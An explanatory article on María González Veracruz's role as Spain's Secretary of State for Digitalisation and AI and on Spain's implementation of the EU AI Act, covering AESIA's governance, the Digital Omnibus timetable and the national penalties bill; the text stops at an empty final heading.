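# María González Veracruz and Spain's implementation of the EU AI Act

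## Her career, her office and the European law it must apply

María González Veracruz (born 11 July 1979) is a Spanish Socialist politician who became Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in September 2024. The post ranks just below minister. Its holder reports to the minister, Óscar López, and runs the Secretariat of State, the part of Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation responsible for digitalisation and AI.

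Her office matters because the European Union leaves most of the enforcement of its AI law to national authorities. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state, but each country has to name the authorities that will do most of the checking and fining, staff them and give them legal powers. In Spain much of that job falls to her ministry, which oversees the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), a state agency in A Coruña that dates from 2023.

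### From Murcia to the ministry

González Veracruz has a degree in biochemistry from the University of Murcia and holds a post as a secondary-school physics and chemistry teacher in the region, according to the press note on her appointment, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024). She sat in Murcia's regional assembly from 2007 to 2011 and in Congress, the lower house of the Spanish parliament, from 2011 to 2019. In 2017 she ran for the leadership of Murcia's Socialists, which her father, Rafael González Tovar, had held, and lost to Diego Conesa. She also served on three national executives of the Socialist party (PSOE), where her areas included science, innovation and new technologies, so she worked on technology policy for the party well before she did so in government.

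The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE), records her appointments to two government posts. In BOE's *Real Decreto 832/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022), King Felipe VI named her Secretary of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure on the proposal of Nadia Calviño, then the economy minister. She held that post for ten days short of two years. BOE's *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024) appointed her to the AI post on López's proposal. Antonio Hernando, until then deputy director of the prime minister's office, took over telecommunications.

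Some accounts put her in the AI post from late 2023, about nine months too early. The mistake may come from that winter's reshuffle. In November 2023 Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez split digital affairs off from the economy ministry. The AI post fell vacant in December, but it went to someone else and González Veracruz stayed in telecommunications. The error matters when judging her record because those nine months include a new national AI strategy and the announcement of the government's language models.

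She was still in office in the autumn of 2026 and very probably still is in early December, though the government she serves in has lost an election. In October the Murcian Socialists put her at the top of their list for Congress (elDiario.es, *María González Veracruz e Irene Jódar Pérez, cabezas de lista del PSRM*, 2026). A notice of a campaign visit on 14 November, *María González Veracruz visitará Los Alcázares* (2026), still gives her title as secretary of state. Shortly before the vote, Reche's *María González Veracruz* (2026) quoted her prediction that Murcia's tenth and last seat would go to either her party or the far-right Vox.

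The conservative People's Party (PP) won the general election of 29 November. In Murcia it took four seats and the Socialists came second, Reche (2026) reported in *El PSOE resiste como segunda fuerza en la Región de Murcia*. A candidate at the top of the second-placed list in a ten-seat region is almost certain to win a seat. Sánchez's government stays on as a caretaker with limited powers until a new one takes office, according to The Straits Times' *Explainer-What happens now after Spain's general election?* (2026), a Reuters report. The new Congress does not meet until 23 December. Together the PP and Vox have 186 of its 350 seats, enough to govern, but they disagree on whether Vox should get ministries, and most of their recent regional deals took months. González Veracruz therefore seems unlikely to be replaced before January. The acting government cannot send new bills to parliament,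 which is a serious limit for an office with unfinished legislation.

### What she inherited

Two people held the AI post before González Veracruz, and much of what people now associate with her started under one of them. Carme Artigas held it from January 2020 to December 2023. She became an adviser to a private equity firm in September 2026, according to El Español's *La ex secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e IA Carme Artigas ficha* (2026). Mayte Ledo held the post from January 2024 until González Veracruz took over that September.

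Under Artigas:

- December 2020: the government presented its first national AI strategy.
- July 2021: it published a Charter of Digital Rights, a statement of principles without legal force.
- June 2022: Spain and the European Commission presented a pilot regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test AI systems against the law's requirements. The decree with its rules followed in November 2023.
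- August 2023: the cabinet approved AESIA's statute.
- December 2023: Spain held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, and Artigas led the Council's side in the final negotiations on the AI Act.

Under Ledo:

- February 2024: Sánchez announced the public language models that became ALIA, a programme for Spanish and the country's other official languages.
- May 2024: the cabinet approved the 2024 AI strategy.

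When González Veracruz took office, the agency already had a statute, the sandbox had a decree and the strategy had a budget. The EU AI Act, which all three were meant to support, had been in force for less than eight weeks, and none of its main duties yet applied. Every main duty that now applies took effect during her tenure, so she is the first person in the post whose job is mainly to carry out the law.

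### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the law in 2021, with stricter rules for uses of AI that can do more harm. The Council and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The final law has four main parts, and a single product can fall under more than one.

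Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. There were originally eight, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrow cases, such as the search for a missing person, and only if national law allows it.

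High-risk systems are legal under strict duties. One group consists of AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The other, in the law's Annex III, covers eight fields:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

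A program that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system. Its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of the data, keep technical records, design it so that a person can oversee it and have its conformity assessed before sale. The employer who uses it is a deployer, with lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers about it. A deployer who puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes on the provider's duties. Mills (2026) stresses this in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* to companies that assume their supplier is responsible for compliance.

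In October 2026, during the election campaign, González Veracruz called AI's effect on jobs one of the labour market's great challenges and a priority to regulate, according to *María González Veracruz* (2026), an item on the news site murcia.com. The AI Act covers only a small part of that subject. It regulates software used to hire people, assign them tasks or dismiss them, but contains no provisions for people whose jobs are lost to automation.

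The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. People must be told that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. A deployer who publishes a deepfake, meaning an AI-made or AI-altered image or recording that falsely appears real, must disclose that it is artificial.

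The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

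### Who enforces it

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities handle most of the rest, namely the bans, the high-risk systems and the transparency duties. A Spanish authority would therefore handle a case against a Spanish bank that uses an unlawful credit-scoring system, but the Commission would handle one against a developer that fails to document its large language model, even if millions of Spaniards use the model.

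Each member state had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market or in use and can order corrections or impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and oversees the organisations that certify AI systems. A country may name several of each, but it must choose one market surveillance authority as the single point of contact for the public and EU institutions.

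By the same date, each state also had to set its own rules on penalties. The AI Act sets only the maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. The higher figure of each pair is the limit, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one. Spain needs a national statute to impose these fines because Article 25 of its Constitution allows penalties only for conduct that was already an offence in law when it occurred. A company can therefore be in breach of the AI Act in Spain while the Spanish authority still lacks a complete legal basis for fining it. The government sent Congress a bill to address this in 2026, well after the European deadline.

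### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. The heaviest duties, those on high-risk systems in the eight fields, were set to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were running late, and on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a delay to these duties.

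The Omnibus is now law. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, less than six months after the proposal, as Fazlioglu, a researcher at the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted. The text, numbered 2026/1744 and dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Sources that describe the delay as a proposal or give August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems are out of date.

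Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives the exact new dates, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same years. The calendar is now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibited practices | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities and setting penalties | Unchanged |
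| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new prohibited practices | Did not exist |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in the eight fields | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay those requirements without altering them. Mills's account supports her on the second point, since the duties on risk management, data and human oversight in the eight fields are the same as before. For a national supervisor, though, the sixteen-month delay matters because it gives time to hire inspectors and get a penalties law through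 parliament before the largest part of the workload arrives. It also leaves job applicants and benefits claimants without the protections that the high-risk rules were meant to give them for sixteen more months.

The Omnibus also shifted some of the work to Brussels by widening the AI Office's enforcement powers and clarifying which systems it supervises, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission had proposed that the Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Under that proposal, the Office would supervise a chatbot whose developer also makes the underlying model, while AESIA and the other Spanish authorities would deal mostly with banks, employers, schools, public bodies and the smaller firms that sell to them.

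The Omnibus added two prohibitions for national authorities to enforce. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, three days after Spain's election, when González Veracruz's government was already only a caretaker.

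## AESIA: how the agency is governed, what it supervises and how it helps companies comply

Spain set up AESIA to enforce the AI Act before the EU had passed it. The agency's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), dates from 22 August 2023, almost a year before the Act entered into force. The draft Act required each country to choose a national supervisor, and the government used an urgent procedure to have one ready. The staff did not get an office for another year and a half.

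### From the statute to A Coruña

Until the European rules applied, most of the agency's work with companies was to be voluntary. It could award quality seals, write guides, run test environments and give non-binding opinions on systems already on the market. Its powers over public bodies were stronger from the start, because the statute lets AESIA examine their AI systems on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether those systems may keep running.

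In June 2024, while Mayte Ledo held the AI post, the government presented the agency's plans in a set of slides, La Moncloa's *AESIA*. Besides enforcing the AI Act, AESIA was to be a "think and do tank" on the limits of automated decisions, work with the EU's AI bodies, promote innovation and take part in the international debate. The slides give credit checks as an example of what AESIA would supervise, but the 2026 bill gives that job to financial regulators. AESIA was also to evaluate ALIA, the government's own language models. Hiring was first on the list of next steps, because the agency still didn't have enough staff.

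AESIA's employees worked from home until February 2025, when they moved into the Casa de Veeduría in A Coruña, according to ESMARTCITY (2025), a trade news site. The agency is using the building temporarily while La Terraza, its official headquarters, is renovated. Its Governing Council held its first in-person meeting in the city on 14 February, reviewed the first months of work and set goals for the year. The AI Act's first bans had started to apply on 2 February.

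### Who runs the agency

González Veracruz is AESIA's president because the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and AI automatically holds that role. She chairs the Governing Council (Consejo Rector), which has eight other members: the agency's director, four officials from the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and an outside AI expert. The minister appoints them. Decisions need a majority, and the president breaks ties.

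González Veracruz and the digital ministry's four officials hold five of the Council's nine votes, even without the director, who answers to her. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), a planning document from August 2024, describes a larger Council with seats for five more ministries, including health, justice and interior. The digital ministry would have lost its majority under that plan. But the Council that met in February 2025 still had the smaller make-up, according to ESMARTCITY.

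The director, Ignasi Belda, runs the agency day to day, managing its staff, signing its contracts and carrying out its budget under guidelines from the ministry. The Council appoints and dismisses the director, but only the president can propose a candidate. The statute sets no fixed term, although the 2024 plan mentions five years.

Penalties go through a separate process, in which one department investigates, the legal division assesses the file and the director normally decides. González Veracruz has no formal role in this process, but she can issue the "resolutions and directives" that the agency's functions require. The statute does not define this broad phrase further.

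In BOE's *Resolución de 27 de mayo de 2025* (2025), González Veracruz signed the appointment of the official in charge of AESIA's test environments. The director had proposed the candidate, who already worked at the agency, and the Council had agreed on 8 May. Her signature completed a process that others had begun, which is roughly how the statute describes a chair's job, but the Council she leads does choose the agency's senior managers.

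### Staff and money

The 2024 plan was for 23 people in the first year and 41 after that, unless the agency gained new powers. The unit that investigates breaches was to start with a head, a technical specialist and a secretary. AESIA estimated its 2024 costs at €5.0 million, about half of it for staff. These plans are little guide to how many inspectors the agency has now, but they show the scale the government intended, which was small for a body that might have to examine hiring software, school admissions systems and benefits algorithms across the country.

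Beyond inspection, the plan also included an AI safety institute, a laboratory of ideas and a national centre to certify high-risk systems. Forty-one people would have had to do all this while also handling complaints and coordinating the other authorities.

On 25 August 2026 the cabinet let AESIA commit more money in future years than the usual limits allow. According to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026), the planned spending comes to €1.1 million in 2026, €3.0 million in 2027 and €2.7 million in 2028. Over the three years, it divides as follows:

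- €2.25 million for outside help with management
- €2.0 million for agreements with university AI chairs
- €1.5 million to set up and run a new regulatory sandbox, all of it in 2027 and 2028
- about €1.0 million for everything else, including €200,000 for AI safety and €100,000 for a file-management system

The decision covers agreements and services but not AESIA's own salaries, so it covers only part of the agency's budget and cannot show whether AESIA has enough inspectors. Most of the new outside spending goes to administration and research partnerships, and money for the sandbox starts only in 2027.

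### How the bill divides supervision

AESIA would not supervise everything. The government's bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), spreads the work over several authorities. The main divisions in its Article 5 are these:

| Authority | Prohibited practices | High-risk systems and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | Harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, reading emotions at work or school | Critical infrastructure, education, employment, most essential services; transparency duties |
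| Data protection authorities, national and regional | Scraping faces for databases, using biometric data to infer sensitive traits | Most biometric identification; migration, asylum and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | Predicting crime from profiling alone, unlawful live facial recognition by police | Law enforcement and the courts |
| Bank of Spain | None | Credit scoring by the institutions it supervises |
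| Securities regulator (CNMV) | None | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Insurance directorate | None | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

The authorities that already check products such as lifts and medical devices would also check the AI inside them, except for radio equipment, which AESIA would handle. If a product authority tells AESIA that it lacks the staff, money or technical means, AESIA would take over until that authority is ready, so this small agency could end up with work that larger ones cannot do.

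The government defends the split on grounds of expertise, an argument that is clear in finance because the Bank of Spain already knows how lenders assess risk. But the split also makes supervision more complex for companies. A bank that uses AI to rank job applicants and to score borrowers would answer to AESIA for the first system and to the Bank of Spain for the second, while the data protection agency could still look at how both handle personal data.

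Several rules are meant to limit the confusion. If an authority's decision may affect another's field, it must ask for that body's opinion, which is due within ten working days. A joint commission, chaired by AESIA, would share information and encourage common criteria. Its decisions would not bind the CGPJ or the independent authorities, so a serious disagreement between them could last. AESIA would also be the single point of contact for the European Commission and other member states.

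AESIA supervises anything that the bill does not assign to another authority. It also supervises new prohibited practices until the cabinet, on a proposal from González Veracruz's office, names another supervisor. This rule would first apply to the two bans that the Digital Omnibus added, since the bill predates them and does not list them.

People who suspect a breach could complain through a single window at AESIA without knowing which authority is responsible. AESIA would have ten working days to pass the complaint to the right authority, which could inspect, order corrections, open a penalty case or close the file with reasons. The complainant would not become a party to a penalty case, however, and so would have limited means to press an authority that decides to do little. The window would mainly help authorities learn of problems, and a job applicant who wants compensation for an unfair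 rejection would have to seek it another way.

### The sandbox and the guides

AESIA's other job is to help companies comply before penalties become necessary. Spain's main experiment with this is the regulatory sandbox that Carme Artigas began. Real Decreto 817/2023 of 8 November, which sets the sandbox's rules, put the Secretariat of State in charge rather than AESIA. The first call for applicants came in December 2024, so the selection and testing took place under González Veracruz.

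The process had four steps:

1. Companies and public bodies applied with a technical description of their system. The organisers weighed its novelty, its social impact and how well its makers could explain it, and looked for a mix of high-risk uses.
2. In spring 2025 the ministry chose twelve high-risk systems, in fields that included biometrics, employment, essential services and medical diagnosis.
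3. Participants worked through the main requirements for such systems, among them risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, using draft guides and advice from experts.
4. They then assessed their own compliance and prepared to monitor the system after its release.

The third step was useful beyond the twelve participants because it showed where the draft guides were unclear. In the fourth, companies assessed themselves against requirements that were not yet in force, so taking part does not prove that a system is lawful.

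For everyone else, AESIA's most useful product is the set of 16 guides it published in December 2025. Two introduce the AI Act and its application with examples, thirteen cover specific duties such as technical documentation or incident reporting, and one explains a set of checklists. They are not binding. A small company that sells one hiring tool and has no legal department probably gains most from them, because the Act requires it to have a risk management system but doesn't explain what a reasonable one looks like. The guides predate the Digital Omnibus but are still accurate on the core requirements.

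The bill would repeal the 2023 decree because it set up a trial of the proposed regulation, as its full title makes clear. The final AI Act requires each country to have a sandbox that meets the Act's own conditions. Under a rule in the Act that postdates the decree, participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are not fined for breaching the Act, although they remain liable for any damage they cause.

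A text published by the Congreso de los Diputados makes AESIA responsible for the new sandbox and lets other supervisors open their own within their fields. Only supervisors may open one, because companies join to find out how the law will apply to them, and advice from a body that will not enforce the law is less useful. Authorities that protect fundamental rights would take part in the coordination where a project concerns them. Moving the sandbox from the Secretariat of State to AESIA also partly separates the people who promote AI from those who tell companies whether a system is acceptable, though the degree of separation depends on AESIA's own independence.

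### What she says supervision is for

González Veracruz set out her view of regulation in an interview with Ángela de la Llana on 6 March 2026. It appeared on the site of TRUST Lab, a cybersecurity laboratory at the Universidad Politécnica de Cartagena that receives money from Spain's state cybersecurity institute. The setting was friendly and the questions were general.

She called the government's position "techno-optimistic" and said regulation should protect people's rights and safety, prevent abuses and make someone accountable when AI does harm. She said it should also give companies legal certainty, which she described as key for economic development. She said companies can use test environments to experiment while meeting their legal obligations. In her account, protecting people and giving companies certainty support each other, and she did not discuss cases where they conflict,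 such as when a supervisor should shut down a profitable system.

When asked for the key points of the national draft law, she mostly described the bans, sandboxes and goals of the European law. She did not mention how powers are divided among Spanish authorities, and the interviewer did not ask about AESIA's independence.

She also said that AESIA was "fully operational and at the service of citizens". This was true in that the agency had a director, staff, an office and published guides, but it was far from complete as an enforcer. AESIA's *Información Institucional*, a short account of its tasks, lists inspection, checks and penalties among its functions, but in March 2026 the government had not yet sent Congress the bill that would let it fine companies.

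AESIA does not appear to have opened any public penalty case under the Act, and its visible output so far consists of advice. The lack of public cases is weak evidence about how active the agency is, because the high-risk duties, which will make up most of its work, do not apply yet, and inquiries may go on without publicity. The bill would make the enforcement record easier to judge by requiring AESIA to publish penalties from all the market surveillance authorities within 15 working days of receiving the details.

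### Is AESIA independent enough?

The objection to the current design is that one office holds too many roles. The Secretariat of State makes AI policy and promotes the technology's use. Its head chairs AESIA and proposes who should direct it. Under the bill, its Directorate-General for AI, which also drafts AI rules, would become the notifying authority for the high-risk fields in Annex III. The Secretariat would also propose supervisors for any new bans. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and without bias. An agency whose president belongs to the government may find that hard when a case could embarrass the government.

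ALIA is the clearest example. In the March interview, González Veracruz listed the models among the government's main AI initiatives, and according to the 2024 slides, AESIA's tasks included evaluating them. Any critical evaluation would therefore come from an agency she chairs and concern a programme her government promotes. This can be a problem even if nobody gives an improper order, because the director has reasons to be careful when serving without a fixed term and when González Veracruz can propose their dismissal.

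The government can partly answer this by pointing to AESIA's statute, which provides for "technical independence" and full autonomy in its work and leaves penalty decisions with the director. The notifying authority would rely on ENAC, the national accreditation body, to assess the organisations that certify AI systems. Other bodies would supervise the most sensitive fields, with the data protection authorities responsible for border control and the CGPJ for the police and the courts. Ministries also commonly supervise product safety in Europe, and Spain's insurance directorate is part of a ministry.

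This answer makes political interference less likely in a case about police facial recognition, but it does little for someone wrongly denied public benefits by an algorithm, because AESIA would supervise most systems of that kind.

The bill suggests that the government does not yet consider AESIA independent enough. It gives the agency supervision of AI meant to influence elections, but only once AESIA has a new legal form. The preamble explains that the AI Act requires a special degree of independence for supervisors in law enforcement, border control, justice and democracy.

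The promised reform would give AESIA full independence in its organisation and work, and the agency would take no instructions from any public or private body when it inspects or imposes penalties. Its managers would be appointed through a transparent process for fixed terms and could be dismissed only on listed grounds. The reform would also guarantee the agency enough staff and money. These changes would remove most of the objection to AESIA, though the notifying authority would still be part of González Veracruz's office.

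The deadline for changing AESIA's legal form is weak. According to the preamble, the change must happen within six months, but the binding provision only obliges the government to start the legislative process within six months of the law's entry into force, and sets no date for finishing it. The provision also leaves the final form open, since the article it cites covers several kinds of public body, from ordinary state agencies to independent authorities. The Secretary of State would continue to chair the agency until a later law settles the matter. The next government will be responsible for proposing that law.

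## The national AI bill: labelling, fines, deepfakes and the protection of minors

Spain still has no law that lets an authority fine a company for breaching the AI Act. The government wrote a bill to change this, but it was still in committee in August 2026 and almost certainly lapsed when parliament dissolved for the November election. Companies in Spain must respect the Act's bans and label their deepfakes, but they face no AI Act fine if they don't.

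### Why a European law needs a Spanish one

The AI Act binds companies directly, but its Article 99 leaves the penalties to member states, and Spain's Constitution prohibits retroactive penalties. Under Law 40/2015, on public administration, an act of parliament must define the infringements, penalties and procedure, according to *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's press note on the bill. A cabinet decree, like the one that gave AESIA its statute, therefore cannot set these rules.

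The ministry once expected to have the law in place by 2 August 2025. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), the note on the first draft, announced that authorities could punish prohibited practices from that date. Sixteen months later they still cannot, and a later law will not apply retroactively. If an employer used software to read its workers' emotions in 2025 and then stopped, the authority will not be able to fine it under a future Spanish law. If the employer is still doing it when a law takes effect, the authority can punish what happens from then on.

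AESIA can meanwhile publish guidance, advise companies and examine AI in public bodies. Its power to order companies to act is less clear. European product law lets a market surveillance authority demand documents, order corrections and take a product off the market, but each country has to designate that authority, and Spain's designation is in Article 5 of the bill. AESIA's 2023 statute gives it a basis for acting now, though a company could challenge an order in court by arguing that the designation is not yet law. Under other laws, the data protection authority can still fine a company that unlawfully uses someone's face or voice.

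### From urgent draft to dissolved parliament

The cabinet approved the first draft on 11 March 2025 and chose the urgent procedure, but it did not approve the final bill until 26 May 2026, more than fourteen months later. Congress's governing board sent the bill to the Economy committee on 8 June, and Congress published it on 12 June, with amendments due by 30 June. In August, a Congress dossier still listed the bill as a matter for the committee.

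Spanish electoral law requires 54 days between the call for an election and the vote, so parliament dissolved in early October. Under Congress's rules, bills still pending at dissolution lapse. This bill could have avoided lapsing only if both chambers had passed it in about a month, which is very unlikely for an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress.

Only two parts of the bill, the penalties for police use of facial recognition and a change to the electoral law, required organic rank and therefore an absolute majority. Without them, a simple majority would have been enough.

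The next government can reuse the text, but it has to send Congress a new bill. Even if it did so quickly, Spain would probably have no fines in place until well into 2027.

Several other EU countries are late too. According to the same dossier, Germany passed its implementing law, including penalties, on 28 July 2026. Italy passed a general AI law in September 2025, but its government was still preparing the decree that adapts national rules to the AI Act. Ireland named its authorities in July 2025 and introduced a bill in June 2026. France was still debating a law that would let the government adopt the necessary measures.

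### How the government softened its first draft

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's first draft, *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, carries the letterhead of González Veracruz's Secretariat of State. It was stricter on companies than the bill that reached Congress.

| Point | Draft of March 2025 | Bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a prohibited practice | €7.5 million to €35 million, or 2% to 7% of turnover | Up to €35 million or 7% |
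| Fine for a serious infringement | €500,000 to €7.5 million, or 1% to 2% | Up to €7.5 million or 1% |
| Fine for a minor infringement | €6,000 to €500,000, or 0.5% to 1% | Up to €500,000 or 0.5% |
| Whose turnover counts | The whole corporate group's | The offending company's |
| Withdrawal of a system after a prohibited practice | Compulsory | Optional, with reasons |
| Compensation for harm | A duty on the offender | No article on it |
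| Live facial recognition by police | Authorisation procedure and penalties | Penalties only |
| AI inventory and delegates in the state sector | None | Required |

The government had good reason to drop the minimum fines, because the AI Act doesn't require them and a minimum of half a million euros could be excessive for a large company's small mistake.

The change on corporate groups is harder to defend. According to the draft's preamble, large companies might otherwise act through small subsidiaries and receive fines too low to deter them. The bill refers only to the offender's "own" turnover, which could lead to disputes over whether the parent company's revenue counts.

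The bill is also more lenient than the draft towards repeat offenders. Under the draft, a second serious infringement of the same kind within two years became very serious, whereas in the bill repetition is only one of the factors an authority weighs when setting the fine.

### Infringements, fines and deadlines

The bill sorts breaches of the AI Act into three classes and sets two maximum fines for the most serious class. Each maximum has a pair of figures and, as in the Act, the lower figure is the limit only for small and medium-sized companies.

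| Class | Main conduct | Maximum fine | Time to decide the case | Time limit for prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 18 months | 5 years |
| Very serious | Not reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% | 18 months | 5 years |
| Serious | Most breaches of the high-risk and transparency duties, obstructing inspectors, misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | 18 months | 3 years |
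| Minor | Formal faults, inaccurate or incomplete information | €500,000 or 0.5% | 9 months | 1 year |

If an authority misses its deadline, the case lapses, but the authority can open a new one until the time limit for prosecution expires.

For most serious infringements, these ceilings are much lower than the European ones, although the preamble describes them as in line. The AI Act sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of the main high-risk duties and the transparency duties, while the bill would set €7.5 million or 1%. The government could argue that the European figures are only upper limits, but the Act also requires penalties to deter, and 1% of turnover may not deter a company that saves more than that by ignoring the rules.

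A company could reduce its proposed fine by a further 25% by admitting responsibility and by another 25% by paying before the decision, provided that it gave up its administrative appeals. For minor infringements, an authority could let a company correct the fault and admit responsibility in return for a formal warning, which AESIA would not publish. If a company ignored a final decision, the authority could impose further fines, each up to 10% of the original, until the company complied.

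### Public bodies

Public bodies would pay no fines, an exemption that the AI Act allows. The supervising authority would declare the infringement, issue a warning and order corrections. The draft also required a reprimand, published in the official gazette, that named the post of any senior official who had ignored technical reports. Under the bill, the decision must instead record that the body ignored earlier orders or reports. It may tighten the corrections, but it may not identify anyone as personally responsible.

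The exemption matters most in areas such as policing, where the state has the most power over people. Under the bill, it is a minor infringement to search recorded footage with facial recognition, for example to find a suspect, without requesting authorisation. Leaving a provider's contact details off the packaging is in the same class. Under the exemption, a police force that failed to request authorisation would receive a warning.

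In place of fines, the bill gives the state sector two duties that do not come from the AI Act. The ministry says it added them after many requests in the public consultation.

One is an inventory of the AI systems that state bodies use in electronic administrative procedures, whether or not they are high-risk. Each entry would name at least the system's provider, deployer and category. A citizen could then learn that an AI system played a part in a decision, but not necessarily how the system worked or how often it was wrong.

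The exceptions are wide, covering defence, national security, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, as well as systems that detect fraud or protect the integrity of the benefits system. The bill would also amend the tax code to keep the tax agency's anti-fraud algorithms confidential. Governments have reasons to hide how they select people for inspection, but anyone such a system wrongly flags has a strong interest in knowing it exists.

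The other duty is to appoint an AI delegate in every state body. The delegate, a permanent employee with technical and legal knowledge of AI, would develop internal policies and advise on assessments of discrimination and fundamental rights. The bill leaves the exact tasks to a later decree and does not guarantee the delegate's independence. Regional and local governments, which run most of Spain's schools and hospitals, would have neither duty.

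### One unlabelled deepfake, step by step

Suppose that a Spanish cosmetics company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion publishes an online advert in which an AI-made double of a famous singer praises its face cream. Nothing tells viewers that the video is artificial. Had the bill become law, the case would run as follows:

1. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires the company, as the deployer, to disclose that the video is artificial. It must do so clearly, at the latest when a viewer first sees it. The singer's consent would not remove this duty.
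2. Article 21 of the bill makes the missing label a serious infringement.
3. AESIA is the competent authority, because it supervises the transparency duties.
4. The singer, or anyone else who sees the advert, complains through AESIA's single window. AESIA can ask for more information, inspect, order the company to add a label, or close the file with reasons.
5. If AESIA finds signs of an infringement, it opens penalty proceedings on its own authority. The company can present evidence and respond, and AESIA has eighteen months to decide. The three-year limit starts only when the infringement ends, so leaving the advert online does not help the company.
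6. The maximum fine is €20 million, since 1% of turnover is more than €7.5 million. If AESIA proposed that amount, the company could halve it by admitting responsibility and paying early.

The AI Act's own ceiling for the same breach is €60 million. A small firm with a turnover of €3 million would face a fine of at most €30,000. AESIA would rarely propose the maximum, because it must consider the harm, the number of people affected, and the company's intent and cooperation.

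The singer would get none of the money and would have to sue separately over the use of her image.

The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and would remain even if Spain never passed a law. The infringement, the procedure and the fine do not exist yet and depend on the bill.

### What the data protection authority objected to

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) reviewed an intermediate version of the bill, and the government acted on some of its objections. AEPD (2026) argued that the authorities that already oversee data processing in criminal justice should supervise police AI, and the final bill gives that job to the judiciary's governing council. AEPD also objected to rules that made independent authorities reliant on AESIA. The government kept AESIA's offer of technical help but added that this help must not affect the authorities' independence.

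The sharpest disagreement was over money. In its impact assessment, the government put the bill's budgetary cost at zero, on the grounds that AESIA already had staff and could help the other authorities with technical work. AEPD replied that this would leave complaints, inspections, product withdrawals and public warnings without funding, contrary to the AI Act's requirement of adequate resources. It had estimated that it needed €3 million for a new AI division with 31 posts and 7 support posts, and later added €450,000 for further duties. The final bill funds none of this. AEPD's objection looks right, because AESIA has no inspectors to lend.

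AEPD also wanted to remove the penalties for police use of live facial recognition. The first draft included a procedure for courts to authorise such use, but the government deleted it and kept the penalties for acting without authorisation. AEPD said these penalties referred to rules that did not exist. The government moved several of these infringements from very serious to serious but did not restore the procedure. It also rejected a request for at least six months to prepare, so the law would have taken effect the day after publication.

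### Errors in the text

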